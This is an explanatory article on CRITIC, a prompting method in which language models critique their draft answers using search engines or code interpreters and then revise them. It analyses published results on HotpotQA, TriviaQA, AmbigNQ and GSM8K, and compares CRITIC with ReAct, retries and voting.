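# CRITIC prompting: language models that write a critique and check their answers with external tools

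## How a CRITIC prompt works

CRITIC is a prompting method in which a large language model checks its own answer with an external tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, and then rewrites the answer. The model first drafts an answer. It then writes a plain-language critique of the draft, which contains both the model's requests to the tool and the tool's results. Finally, it writes a new answer using the question, the draft and the critique. Gou, Shao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft introduced the method in *CRITIC* (2023), which was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They tested it on factual questions, arithmetic word problems and making text less toxic, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2.

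Language models state false things fluently, and a model that only rereads its answer has just the knowledge that produced the mistake. CRITIC therefore gives the model outside information, such as a search result or an error message. The model also writes an assessment using that information, and it isn't obvious whether the information or the assessment is responsible for any improvement. Perhaps the model would do as well if it used the tool again without writing an assessment, or if it simply tried the task again.

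### Prompts, reasoning steps and tools

A language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. If a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved case, the model tends to continue the pattern. This technique, called few-shot prompting or in-context learning, lets a user give the model a new task without changing its weights. CRITIC relies on it entirely, because the model writes the critique, including its headings and tool calls, by imitating worked examples in the prompt.

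In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put intermediate reasoning steps into the worked examples so that the model would write such steps before its own answers. When a model prompted this way is asked which of two magazines began first, it writes down both founding years and compares them before naming the magazine. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems.

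Models of that generation often reasoned correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time will get a chain of fifty additions right less than 1% of the time. In their method, program of thoughts (PoT), the model writes its reasoning as a short Python program and an interpreter does the calculations. On GSM8K, OpenAI's Codex model scored 71.6% with PoT, compared with 63.1% with chain of thought. Adding a calculator to chain of thought raised the score to only 65.4%, so most of the gain came from having the model reason in code rather than from correcting its arithmetic.

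A model chooses each word from a range of possible next words, each with its own probability. Taking the likeliest word every time (greedy decoding) gives essentially the same text on every run, while drawing at random from the likelier words gives different texts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) presents a method that samples several chains of thought in this second way and keeps the answer that most of them reach. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over 40 samples raised Codex's score on GSM8K from 63.1% to 78.0%, a larger gain than the switch to programs had brought. Because voting achieved this without tools or critiques, any method that uses extra computation to revise an answer ought to be compared with it.

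ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, uses tools from the start. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted PaLM to alternate between writing a short thought, taking an action such as a Wikipedia search, and reading the resulting observation, until it chose to finish with an answer. The model never critiques a complete draft. In a sample of failed runs on multi-hop questions, Yao and colleagues attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thought and search, and another 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

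### The two datasets and how to score them

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 113,000 question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia, written so that a solver has to combine facts from more than one article. Some questions ask for a comparison between two things. Others refer to a person only through a film or an award, so the solver has to identify the person before looking up the fact. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes the two versions of the dataset's official test. One gives the system ten articles, two of which contain the supporting facts, and the other requires it to find the articles itself. ReAct and CRITIC give the model only the question, and it has to answer using its memory and searches. For budget reasons, Gou and colleagues sampled 500 questions from each of their question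 datasets (the HotpotQA development set alone has 7,405), so a score near 40% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

Short answers get two scores. Exact match (EM) gives credit only when the model's answer and the reference are the same string. F1 gives partial credit for shared words: if $p$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and $r$ the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

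$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

One of Gou and colleagues' own cases shows how harsh this scoring can be. A question asked for the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, and the dataset's answer was Darryl Keen. The revised answer named Alex Woodman (since September 2021) and Darryl Keen (until July 2021), which was correct and more up to date than the reference. Its ten words include the two reference words, so $p = 0.2$, $r = 1$ and F1 is 0.33, while EM is zero.

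GSM8K is easier to grade because every answer is a number. Gou and colleagues test on all 1,319 problems in the test set, round each program's output, and compare it with the reference answer.

The CRITIC paper also reports every result a second time in an oracle setting, marked CRITIC\*. There the known right answer determines which drafts are revised, and correct drafts stay as they are, so revision cannot lower the score. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, illustrates this with figures that Huang and colleagues had published for GPT-4, which went from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 under a procedure of this type. Since those 191 answers were left unchanged, the gain must consist of four repaired answers and no damage. People with real questions have no answer key, so oracle scores measure how well a method repairs errors that someone else has already found.

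### The algorithm, step by step

Gou and colleagues write $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $x$ for the question, $\wp$ for the prompt with its worked examples, $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of tools and $n$ for the maximum number of rounds. The sign $\oplus$ means that one piece of text follows another, and $\sim$ means that the model generates the text on the left given the text on the right.

1. The model drafts an answer: $\hat{y}_0 \sim P_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x)$.
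2. With the question and the current answer in view, and with access to the tools, it writes a critique: $c_i \sim P_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat{y}_i, \mathcal{T})$.
3. If the critique comes out in favour of the answer, the procedure returns $\hat{y}_i$ and stops.
4. Otherwise the model revises, now conditioned on question, answer and critique together: $\hat{y}_{i+1} \sim P_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat{y}_i \oplus c_i)$.
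5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until round $n$, and the last answer stands.

In CRITIC, the model always drafts an answer first, then critiques it, then revises it. On factual questions, the draft comes from the model's memory alone. In ReAct, by contrast, the model writes thoughts to guide its search before it has an answer.

In step 2, the model writes only part of the critique $c_i$. When it produces a search query, the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the result after the query, and the model continues from there. The critique that reaches step 4 therefore contains tool feedback (what the program returned) and the model's remarks about it, so removing the critique from the algorithm as written would remove both.

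### What the worked examples contain

In the examples for factual questions, the line "What's the problem with the above answer?" introduces the critique, which has two numbered checks. The first, plausibility, covers only whether the answer is the right kind of thing. For example, "1947" passes if the answer should be a year. The second, truthfulness, takes up the rest of the critique and involves searching. The model usually searches for the question itself, then for the claim in its draft answer, and writes a sentence after each result on whether it is relevant. If the evidence is thin, the model runs more searches. It ends the critique with a verdict, then restates the question and gives the answer it now considers most likely.

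In one worked example, the question is who played Wilma's mother in the film of *The Flintstones*, and the draft answer is Elizabeth Perkins. The answer passes the first check because it is a name. A search for the question, restricted to Wikipedia, returns a page on Perkins that doesn't mention Wilma's mother. A search for the draft's claim returns the cast list, which shows that Perkins plays Wilma and Elizabeth Taylor plays her mother. A third search, for the original question but not restricted to Wikipedia, confirms that it was Taylor, and the model corrects its answer.

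The same question also appears in the prompt that Gou and colleagues wrote for their ReAct baseline, where the model has no draft. Its first search returns the same useless page about Perkins. It then drops the restriction to Wikipedia, and the second search returns Elizabeth Taylor. On this question, checking the draft did turn up the cast list, but searching again with a looser query reached the same answer in fewer steps. One hand-picked example can't show which method works better on average, but it is a reason to compare "draft, critique, revise" with "search again".

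For arithmetic the line becomes "What's the problem with the above code?", and it follows two pieces of feedback from the interpreter, an error message (if there is one) and the final value of a variable named `answer`. The critique again has two parts, a judgment of whether the value makes sense and then, usually, a check of the program a few lines at a time. The four worked examples in the GSM8K prompt are a correct program, one that crashes because it uses a variable before defining it, one that gives minus four as the number of pizza slices left, and one that gives a believable but wrong cost for flour. The interpreter's feedback helps a great deal with the crash and the negative answer, but little with the flour, where the model must spot the mistake by reading.

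The worked example with the correct program also ends in a rewrite. After approving every line, the critique offers a better solution and a new program. The model follows this pattern in a case that Gou and colleagues list as a failure. Of 20 dance students, 20% take contemporary, a quarter of the remainder take jazz, and the question is what percentage take hip-hop. The draft program subtracts 20 and 25 from 100 and gets 55. The model's critique misses the error and marks both the answer as reasonable and the code as correct. The model still writes a "better solution", which works through the head counts and gets the right answer, 60.

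For detoxification, the tool is Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. The critique is a one-line template filled in with the highest score and includes no assessment from the model.

### Rounds, stopping rules and cost

In practice the stopping rule differs a little from step 3. Gou and colleagues allow up to three rounds of correction for factual questions and four for programs. They stop early if the answer, or the result of running the program, stays the same for two corrections in a row. Neither rule uses the correct answer, so the process stops just as early when the model repeats a wrong answer as when it repeats a right one.

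The search tool takes a query, opens the top web page from Google and extracts at most 400 characters around the matching snippet, with a limit of seven interactions. Gou and colleagues use greedy decoding for drafts in both tasks, but they use random sampling for revised programs so that the model doesn't keep producing the same code. Each round of arithmetic correction is therefore also a new random sample.

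Each round adds a critique, its tool calls and a new answer, and Gou and colleagues report that the running time grows linearly with the number of rounds. For programs, they report that two corrections add about twice the running time of the PoT baseline. Self-consistency also needs more computation as it takes more samples, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount. In the factual tests, the OpenAI models used ten samples for self-consistency and at most three corrections for CRITIC, but each correction is much longer than a single chain of thought.

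### Related methods of the same period

Several groups were working on ways to prompt models to revise their output at about the same time, and their methods are easiest to tell apart by where the feedback comes from. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field this way, into separate families for self-critique, externally grounded critique and memory of past attempts.

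| Method | What the model writes | Where the feedback comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | A critique of its own output, then a revision | The same model |
| Reflexion | A reflection after a failed attempt, for use in the next attempt | The same model, prompted by a signal of failure |
| Self-Debug | An explanation of its program, then a corrected program | The same model, plus execution results where tests exist |
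| RARR | Queries about a finished text, then edits to it | Retrieved documents |
| CRITIC | A critique with tool calls inside it, then a revision | The same model, reading a search engine or interpreter |

Self-Refine is the clearest example of intrinsic self-correction, which is revision without tools, labels or other outside information. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) insist that intrinsic self-correction must be kept separate from methods like CRITIC, because a gain that relies on outside feedback does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. Reflexion differs from CRITIC mainly in timing. After an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection on it and starts the task over with that reflection in the prompt, so Reflexion requires some way to detect the failure.

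Self-critique can still fail when the model uses a tool. Tayal and colleagues describe how the model may draw the wrong conclusion from accurate tool output, for instance by blaming the wrong line for an error message.

### When revision raises accuracy

Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model gets right at first. Let the fix rate $f$ be the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate $b$ the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. After revision the model still has the right answers that survived, $a(1-b)$, and has gained the repaired ones, $(1-a)f$. Subtracting the original $a$ leaves

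$$\Delta = (1-a)\,f - a\,b.$$

This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any set of questions with answers recorded before and after revision. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula that calls $1-b$ the "confidence level" and $f$ the "critique score". Reitich states the identity in the form above with different letters.

Accuracy goes up only if the fix rate exceeds the break rate by a sufficient factor:

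$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At $a = 0.725$, the starting accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo with PoT on GSM8K, the factor is $0.725/0.275$, or about 2.6. At $a = 0.955$, GPT-4's score of 191 out of 200, it is $0.955/0.045$, or about 21. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats this as a base-rate effect, because a strong model has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to repair.

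CRITIC's effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. By Gou and colleagues' error counts, CRITIC fixed 32.2% of gpt-3.5-turbo's wrong programs and broke 4.3% of its right ones. The fix rate was about 7.5 times the break rate, well above the 2.6 times needed for a gain when the model starts at 72.5%. These rates imply a gain of $0.275 \times 0.322 - 0.725 \times 0.043 = 0.057$, which matches the published 5.7 points. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 95.5% would lose about 2.7 points. At that level, a break rate above roughly 4.7% would lower accuracy even if CRITIC fixed every wrong program. Chen and colleagues had already reached 97.2% on GSM8K using GPT-4 with PoT, and at that accuracy the fix rate would have to be about 35 times the break rate just to avoid a loss.

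A critique can influence these rates in two ways, since it decides whether to revise and it also shapes the revision. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the two for intrinsic self-correction. Suppose some rule picks out answers for revision, catching a share $t$ of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a share $u$ of the right ones. If revision then repairs a share $r$ of the wrong answers it receives and damages a share $d$ of the right ones, the identity becomes

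$$\Delta = (1-a)\,t\,r - a\,u\,d.$$

An oracle sets $t = 1$ and $u = 0$, which removes the damage term and leaves only the repair rate to measure. Revising every answer sets both to 1. A good critique would have values close to the oracle's, and the formula shows that it could be useful by leaving right answers alone, even if its advice about the wrong ones were worthless.

The wording of the request affects both the fix rate and the break rate, often in the same direction. Yang and colleagues asked the small open model Llama3-8B-Instruct to reconsider its GSM8K answers without any tool. Simply repeating the question gave a fix rate of 44.9% and a break rate of 8.3%. A prompt that encouraged the model to look for errors raised them to 47.9% and 22.3%. The model's initial accuracy was 71.0%, so by the identity it gains about seven points with the first wording and loses about two with the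 second. CRITIC's opening question presupposes that the answer has a problem, which should make a model too ready to change its answer. The tool results and the worked examples in which the draft survives the check counteract this tendency.

The rates at which a model fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones also depend on the text it is given. Reitich had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 of its 81 errors but broke 114 of its 419 right answers, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, it fixed 263 of its 327 errors and broke 10 of its 173 right answers, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Neither model was asked for a critique. Giving a model more text to read can change its answers even without a critique, and it does harm when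 the text is worse than what the model would have produced unaided.

### Three alternatives to a written critique

If the question is whether the critique adds anything, it needs something to compete with, and later experiments use three rivals.

In ReAct, the model searches from the start and uses the tool to build its answer, so there is no draft and no critique of one. Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with ReAct, using their own search tool in place of Yao and colleagues' Wikipedia interface, and CRITIC did better on average. They attribute the advantage partly to combining the model's own knowledge with outside feedback. That explanation concerns the draft, which the model writes from memory, and it would hold just as well if only search results, without a critique, came between the draft and the revision.

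The model can also re-query, which means keeping its draft and calling the tool again, with the same query or a new one, without first writing an assessment of the answer. Re-querying is closer to CRITIC than it looks, because the first two searches in the worked examples usually look up the question and then the draft's claim. A short script could send both queries and paste the results under the draft. The critique might still help in later searches, when the model notices what is missing and writes a query to find it.

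Plain retry attempts the task afresh, with no text carried over from earlier failures. Repeated attempts are powerful whenever there is a way to know when to stop. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%. Attempts by the same model are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, if an experiment compares a single attempt with a model that reflects and tries again until it passes, most of the gains attributed to reflection will come from the retries.

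Gou and colleagues tested something like plain retry, which they called rejection sampling. They generated several new chains of thought per question, kept whichever scored best against the known answer, and compared the result with CRITIC\*. CRITIC\* did better in most of the comparisons with the two OpenAI models, and they took this as evidence that critiques guide the model away from its errors. But the retries had neither critiques nor access to search, and the lack of either could explain the difference.

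Gou and colleagues' other ablation (a test that removes one component to see what it contributed) keeps the critique and removes the tool. On factual questions, the prompt stays the same, but the model has to make up the evidence itself. On arithmetic, the text omits the interpreter's messages. Together with the unrevised drafts, this gives results for neither tool nor critique, for a critique alone, and for both. They never tested tool calls without a critique, so their experiments show that the tool matters to CRITIC, but not whether the written critique matters once the tool results are available.

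The ReAct experiments include a version of that missing test. Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from their worked examples but kept the searches and results. On HotpotQA, PaLM scored 25.7% exact match without thoughts and 27.4% with them. On Fever, a set of factual claims to verify, accuracy was 58.9% without thoughts and 60.9% with them. But these thoughts plan searches and assemble an answer, and none of them assesses a finished draft, so the gains of about two points are at most a hint about CRITIC.

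## Multi-hop questions checked with a search engine

Gou and colleagues gave CRITIC and ReAct the same search tool, so their question-answering experiment comes closer than the ReAct ablation to testing whether judging a finished answer helps. The 2023 experiment covered the two OpenAI models and LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The team stored the Google results it collected between January and April of that year, so a repeated query always returned the same text.

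Besides HotpotQA, the experiments used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and AmbigNQ, a set of search-engine questions for which annotators recorded more than one acceptable answer. The sample from each dataset had 500 questions. CRITIC's drafts were chains of thought. Its searches could return only 400 characters at a time, which is very little for a question that needs facts from two articles.

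### Two transcripts

One HotpotQA question asks which screenwriter with credits for *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. From memory, the model identified the film as *The Family Man* and named David Diamond as its writer. It then searched for the question and got a line from David Weissman's Wikipedia page saying that Don Jakoby turned his story for *Evolution* into a screenplay "along with Diamond and Weissman". Next it searched for the claim that Diamond co-wrote *The Family Man* and got a page about Diamond and Weissman's writing partnership. The model concluded that its answer needed major revision and changed it to David Weissman, the dataset's answer.

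According to the evidence that the model had just retrieved, Diamond and Weissman wrote both films together, so the draft answer was already true. Gou and colleagues nevertheless present the revision as the correction of an untrue fact. Either name answers the question, but HotpotQA accepts only one of them, so the revision raised EM from zero to one without making the answer more accurate. The search results favoured Weissman only in that the first one came from his Wikipedia page.

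In another case the model did replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The badly worded question asks in what city the Tennessee Volunteers football team "plays as a member for a conference". The model's draft correctly answered Birmingham, Alabama, explaining that the team belongs to the Southeastern Conference, which has its headquarters there. A search for the question returned a line placing the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, and a search for the draft's claim returned a fact box listing Birmingham as the conference's headquarters. The model noted that the evidence supported Birmingham as the headquarters, but rejected the answer because it supposedly answered a different question, and changed it to Knoxville.

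Both search results were accurate, and one of them confirmed the draft. The model made its mistake in the sentence it wrote afterwards. If a script had pasted the two results under the draft without an assessment, the model might have kept Birmingham, though the results also mentioned Knoxville, which could have misled it even without a critique. The revision doesn't change the EM score, because the draft already failed to match the reference answer, "Birmingham, Alabama". F1 falls from 0.67 for the draft to zero for the revision.

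### What search adds, and what ReAct gets without a critique

These are the HotpotQA scores for gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Method | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| CRITIC's critique without search | 33.1 | 46.1 |
| ReAct | 39.1 | 50.2 |
| CRITIC | 40.3 | 52.9 |
| CRITIC applied to ReAct's answer | 37.9 | 50.0 |

CRITIC raised EM by 7.6 points over the draft, but by only 0.4 points without the search tool, so search accounts for nearly all of the EM gain. The critique alone contributed more to F1, producing 3.3 of the 10.1 points gained.

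ReAct, which had search but no draft to criticise, scored only 1.2 EM points below CRITIC. All five EM scores fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 499 (one question seems to have been dropped), with 195 for ReAct and 201 for CRITIC, a difference of six questions.

A lead of six questions could easily be due to chance. If the two methods are equally good and exactly one of them is right on $d$ of the questions, the gap between their totals has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}$. Six is at least two standard deviations only if $d$ is nine or less. The methods start from different places and send different queries, so $d$ is very probably far more than nine out of 499. CRITIC also had up to three rounds of searching, while ReAct had one pass.

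Gou and colleagues call CRITIC "significantly superior" to ReAct and cite an average lead of 8.2 F1 points for this model across all three datasets. The lead on HotpotQA was 2.7 points, so most of the average came from TriviaQA and AmbigNQ.

When the model applied CRITIC to answers that ReAct had already found by searching, the number of right answers fell from 195 to 189. This difference is also only six questions, so it deserves the same caution. Still, if the critique were good at judging evidence, it should have helped here, because the model could review each answer and run more searches. One likely reason it didn't is that CRITIC uses the same search tool as ReAct. Where ReAct failed because Google's top page held nothing useful, a critique that sends similar queries will often get the same page back.

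For perspective, the best trained system that Gou and colleagues cite for HotpotQA scored 67.5 EM, far above anything they got by prompting.

### TriviaQA, AmbigNQ and the other models

On TriviaQA, gpt-3.5-turbo did worse when it searched from the start than when it didn't search. ReAct scored 63.7 EM, against 70.4 for a direct answer and 72.9 for chain of thought, while CRITIC scored 75.1. Models often already remember quiz facts. ReAct asks the model to build its answer from search results, so a poor extract can override a fact the model remembered. CRITIC keeps the remembered answer in the prompt while the model checks it against search results. Applying CRITIC to ReAct's answers raised their score to 75.5.

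Most of CRITIC's twelve-point advantage over ReAct on TriviaQA comes from keeping correct answers that the model can already give without searching, rather than from the critique. Methods that never search can keep those answers too. Self-consistency, which votes over ten sampled chains of thought, scored 75.4, and the critique without search scored 73.5.

AmbigNQ is better evidence for CRITIC. Chain of thought scored 51.8 there, searching from the start with ReAct scored 52.0, and voting over several samples scored 52.6, while CRITIC scored 62.0. Applying CRITIC to ReAct's answers raised their score to 60.4. Critique without search reached 55.2, a third of CRITIC's gain over chain of thought. It is unclear whether the rest of the gain required assessing the draft or only the extra searches that came with the assessment.

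CRITIC did better against ReAct with the other models than with gpt-3.5-turbo. On HotpotQA it led ReAct by 3.8 EM points with text-davinci-003, and by 8.2, 6.0 and 7.2 points with LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B. Applying CRITIC to ReAct's answers raised the score with all four models, most with LLaMA-2-70B, from 29.3 to 36.9.

Part of that lead comes from ReAct doing badly. LLaMA-2-7B scored 20.6 with ReAct and 24.0 with a plain chain of thought, and the 70B model scored 29.3 and 29.5. These models didn't benefit from searching while they reasoned, but they did from searching after a complete draft. Drafting first may be easier for a weaker model because the worked examples fix most of the queries in advance. The LLaMA-2 scores are also noisier. Most are whole or half percentages, as they would be for about 200 questions, and a sample of that size has an error of more than three points either way.

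### Answers repaired and answers broken

The oracle scores make it possible to estimate CRITIC's fix rate and break rate on these datasets. In the oracle setting the model revises only wrong drafts, so the rise from the draft's score to the CRITIC\* score consists of repairs. Ordinary CRITIC revises everything, and the shortfall from CRITIC\* to CRITIC is the damage. If $a$ is the accuracy of the drafts, then

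$$f = \frac{\text{CRITIC}^* - a}{1-a}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{CRITIC}^* - \text{CRITIC}}{a}.$$

For gpt-3.5-turbo, measured by EM, this gives:

| Dataset | Draft | CRITIC | CRITIC\* | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 62.0 | 69.6 | 37% | 15% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 30% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 17% | 12% |

These are estimates. The oracle run may also keep later rounds from changing an answer that an early round repaired, and EM counts an answer as broken if the model merely rewords it. HotpotQA still stands out, because CRITIC repaired about one in six wrong answers there and spoiled about one in eight right ones. It raised the score anyway because two thirds of the drafts were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started above roughly 58% accuracy would get worse.

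The break rate depends partly on how well the critique separates right drafts from wrong ones. Gou and colleagues measured this by having gpt-3.5-turbo write its critique, with searches, and then rate the draft on a four-step scale from absolutely correct to absolutely wrong. On HotpotQA, these verdicts were right 76.5% of the time. When asked only whether its answer was true, the model was right 54.0% of the time, less than the 59.1% it would have scored by calling every draft wrong.

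The CRITIC paper also reports AUROC, the chance that a right draft gets a higher rating than a wrong one. On the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA, CRITIC scored 0.831, the same as a method that uses no search or critique and instead samples twenty answers and counts how many agree with the draft. On the other two datasets, CRITIC scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher than this method.

### Fresh samples chosen with the answer key

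Gou and colleagues base their claim that critiques steer the model away from its errors on the comparison of CRITIC\* with rejection sampling, which keeps the best-scoring of several fresh attempts. Averaged over the three datasets, CRITIC\* was ahead by 4.5 EM points for text-davinci-003 and 3.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The HotpotQA scores for all five models tell a more mixed story:

| Model | CRITIC\* | Best of the fresh samples |
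|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 43.1 | 40.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 44.3 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.6 | 30.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 39.5 | 44.2 |

Fresh samples beat CRITIC\* with every size of LLaMA-2, and by more as the model grew, even though they had no access to search. They also won on TriviaQA with gpt-3.5-turbo (82.0 against 80.9) and LLaMA-2-13B (75.0 against 59.5). On AmbigNQ, CRITIC\* won with all five models. Critiques beat new attempts only for some pairings of model and dataset, and the average for the two OpenAI models doesn't show the exceptions.

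Both columns' scores rely on the answer key. For CRITIC\*, the key is used to identify the drafts that need revising, and the model then has to find the right answer. The fresh samples get more help, because the key is used to select a right answer from among them. Their score is therefore the share of questions on which at least one sample was right.

Guessing also helps under both procedures on HotpotQA, because many of its comparison questions offer only two candidates. One question is whether Badly Drawn Boy or Wolf Alice has the higher ratio of instruments to people. The model first answered Wolf Alice. After four searches it switched to Badly Drawn Boy, the dataset's answer, and explained that he is "a solo act with four people" and that Wolf Alice, a four-piece rock band, has one instrument. Gou and colleagues list this as a successful repair of the model's reasoning. With only two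 candidates, any switch from a wrong answer produces the right one, and so does drawing a few random samples and using the answer key to choose among them.

### What was wrong with the wrong answers

Gou and colleagues read 100 HotpotQA cases to see which mistakes remained, and sorted them by type of error for chain of thought and for CRITIC. The percentages add up to 99 in one column and 100 in the other, so they are shares of each method's own failures, not of all questions.

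Hallucination, which here includes misread evidence as well as invented facts, made up 36% of chain of thought's failures and 7% of CRITIC's. Hallucinations also fell as a share of all questions. If the cases came from gpt-3.5-turbo, whose drafts failed on 59% of the questions by the F1 threshold used in this analysis, that share fell from about a fifth to about 4%. Empty or undefined answers fell from 18% of failures to 5%.

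Other kinds of failure made up a larger share of the total. Reasoning errors rose from 5% to 10%, and another 10% of CRITIC's failures were correct drafts that it had changed to wrong answers, like the one about Tennessee. Refusals rose from 2% to 12%. Gou and colleagues consider refusal proper when the evidence is missing, which is arguably right, but a refusal is scored as a wrong answer under EM and F1.

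One of these refusals shows how a critique can fail to improve the next search. The question was how many of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics went to Americans. The model's draft answer was 22, and the correct answer was 21. The model ran five searches. After nearly every one, it correctly wrote that the number of titles was missing, then sent almost the same query again, restricted to a different website. Two of the five results repeated an earlier page. The last was an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* extract that broke off just after mentioning the track and field events. Identifying the missing information didn't help, because the model had no better query to send and no way to read further down the page.

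Human readers blamed the dataset for 49% of the CRITIC answers that the automatic score rejected, the largest category in CRITIC's column. Either the answer was right but worded differently (37%), or the reference was wrong (10%) or out of date (2%). For chain of thought the total was 29%, so the automatic scores understate how much CRITIC improved on its drafts. The six-question lead over ReAct is also even harder to interpret, because nobody sorted ReAct's failures in the same way, and a few answers in unexpected wording could produce or erase it.

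### Later comparisons with repeated search

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 use stronger models, often trained to search, and come closer to comparing a critique with more searching. *Critic-R* (Alam, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) starts with Search-R1, a version of the open model Qwen2.5 trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. After each search, Search-R1 writes down what is missing from the result. A separate critic model uses these remarks to judge whether the result is good enough and, if it isn't, rewrites the query, up to twice. The critic judges search results rather than a finished answer, as CRITIC's critique does.

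On the full HotpotQA development set of 7,405 questions, the best critic raised the 14-billion-parameter Search-R1 from 41.5 to 44.3 EM, a gain far outside sampling error with that many questions. Alam and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic's verdict and rewriting rather than to "the extra forward passes alone". But their control removes the extra searches along with the critic, so it can't separate their effects. In another of their runs, letting each search return three documents instead of one gave 45.4 EM without a critic, which suggests that the gain may come simply from retrieving more text.

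Retrieving more documents didn't always beat adding a critic. On MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-hop questions, the best critic scored 22.2 with one document per search. Without a critic, the score was 20.9 with three documents and 23.2 with five. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the best critic matched the score for five documents without a critic.

Alam and colleagues also tested the effect of removing only the written remarks while keeping the searches. They used the documents that the critic had accepted and rejected to train a new retriever, the program that picks documents for a query. They then collected the data again with a critic that saw the query and documents but not Search-R1's remarks. The retriever trained on data collected with the remarks scored 42.9 on HotpotQA with one document per search. The one trained on data collected without them scored 39.3, below the untrained retriever's 41.5.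 The remarks evidently helped the critic tell useful documents from useless ones. However, they improved a training set, which is different from improving the answer to the question at hand.

Shaikh (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, measured repeated search without critique. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters split each question into sub-questions, the software searched for them one after another, and the model saw the results only when it wrote the answer. On 5,000 HotpotQA questions, one search gave 46.1 EM, two gave 52.9 and five gave 53.2. Shaikh concludes that a short loop provides most of the benefit.

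The size of the jump from one search to two is misleading, however. In the one-search condition the software looked up only the first sub-question, so it never searched for the other half of the problem. When Shaikh turned off the splitting and ran a single search with the whole question, the score was 51.9. Compared with that, several planned searches were worth 1.4 points, about as much as CRITIC's lead over ReAct. (The absolute scores aren't comparable with CRITIC's, since Shaikh used the version of HotpotQA that comes with ten articles per question.)

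Repeating a search can fix only some errors. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) separates cases where the search missed the relevant passage from cases where it found the passage but the passage lacked the needed fact. Searching again raised accuracy in the first group by 8.6%, or by 25.3% when a second program re-ranked the results. In the second group, which made up 27.3% of all reasoning steps, accuracy fell by 0.5%. When writing a critique, the model could in principle recognise that the fact is missing and try a different source, but the 1904 Olympics question showed that recognising the problem isn't enough.

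Some newer systems use a critique mainly to decide whether to search again. In *PRISMA* (2026), an inspecting agent triggers a recovery step when it finds a fault, which raised the exact-match score on 500 MuSiQue questions from 28.4 to 30.6. That is a gain of eleven questions, and the comparison did not test other ways of using the extra computation. *Knowing You Don't Know* (2025) reports that a system with a critic but no permission to search gave fewer exact matches than the same model answering directly, mainly because the critic sometimes rejected right answers.

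Checking shows its clearest advantage on much harder questions. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested the open model GLM-4.5 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's collection of facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to confirm. A majority vote over eight runs per question got 35.7% right. Going from eight runs to 32 raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls per question. When the model instead used its own searches to check the original eight answers, and the vote was weighted by its confidence, accuracy reached 45% with only about 100 more calls. With only 100 questions, the four-point difference in accuracy means little, but the difference in tool calls is large.

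The saving exists because GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer and only 18 to check one. HotpotQA questions mostly need two facts, and CRITIC's critique starts by searching for the question again, so checking there takes about as much work as answering. That may be why CRITIC gained so little over ReAct on HotpotQA. Unlike in CRITIC, the model in Zeng and colleagues' work never rewrote an answer. The check was used only to choose among finished answers, so a faulty check could pass over a right answer but couldn't change it to a wrong one.

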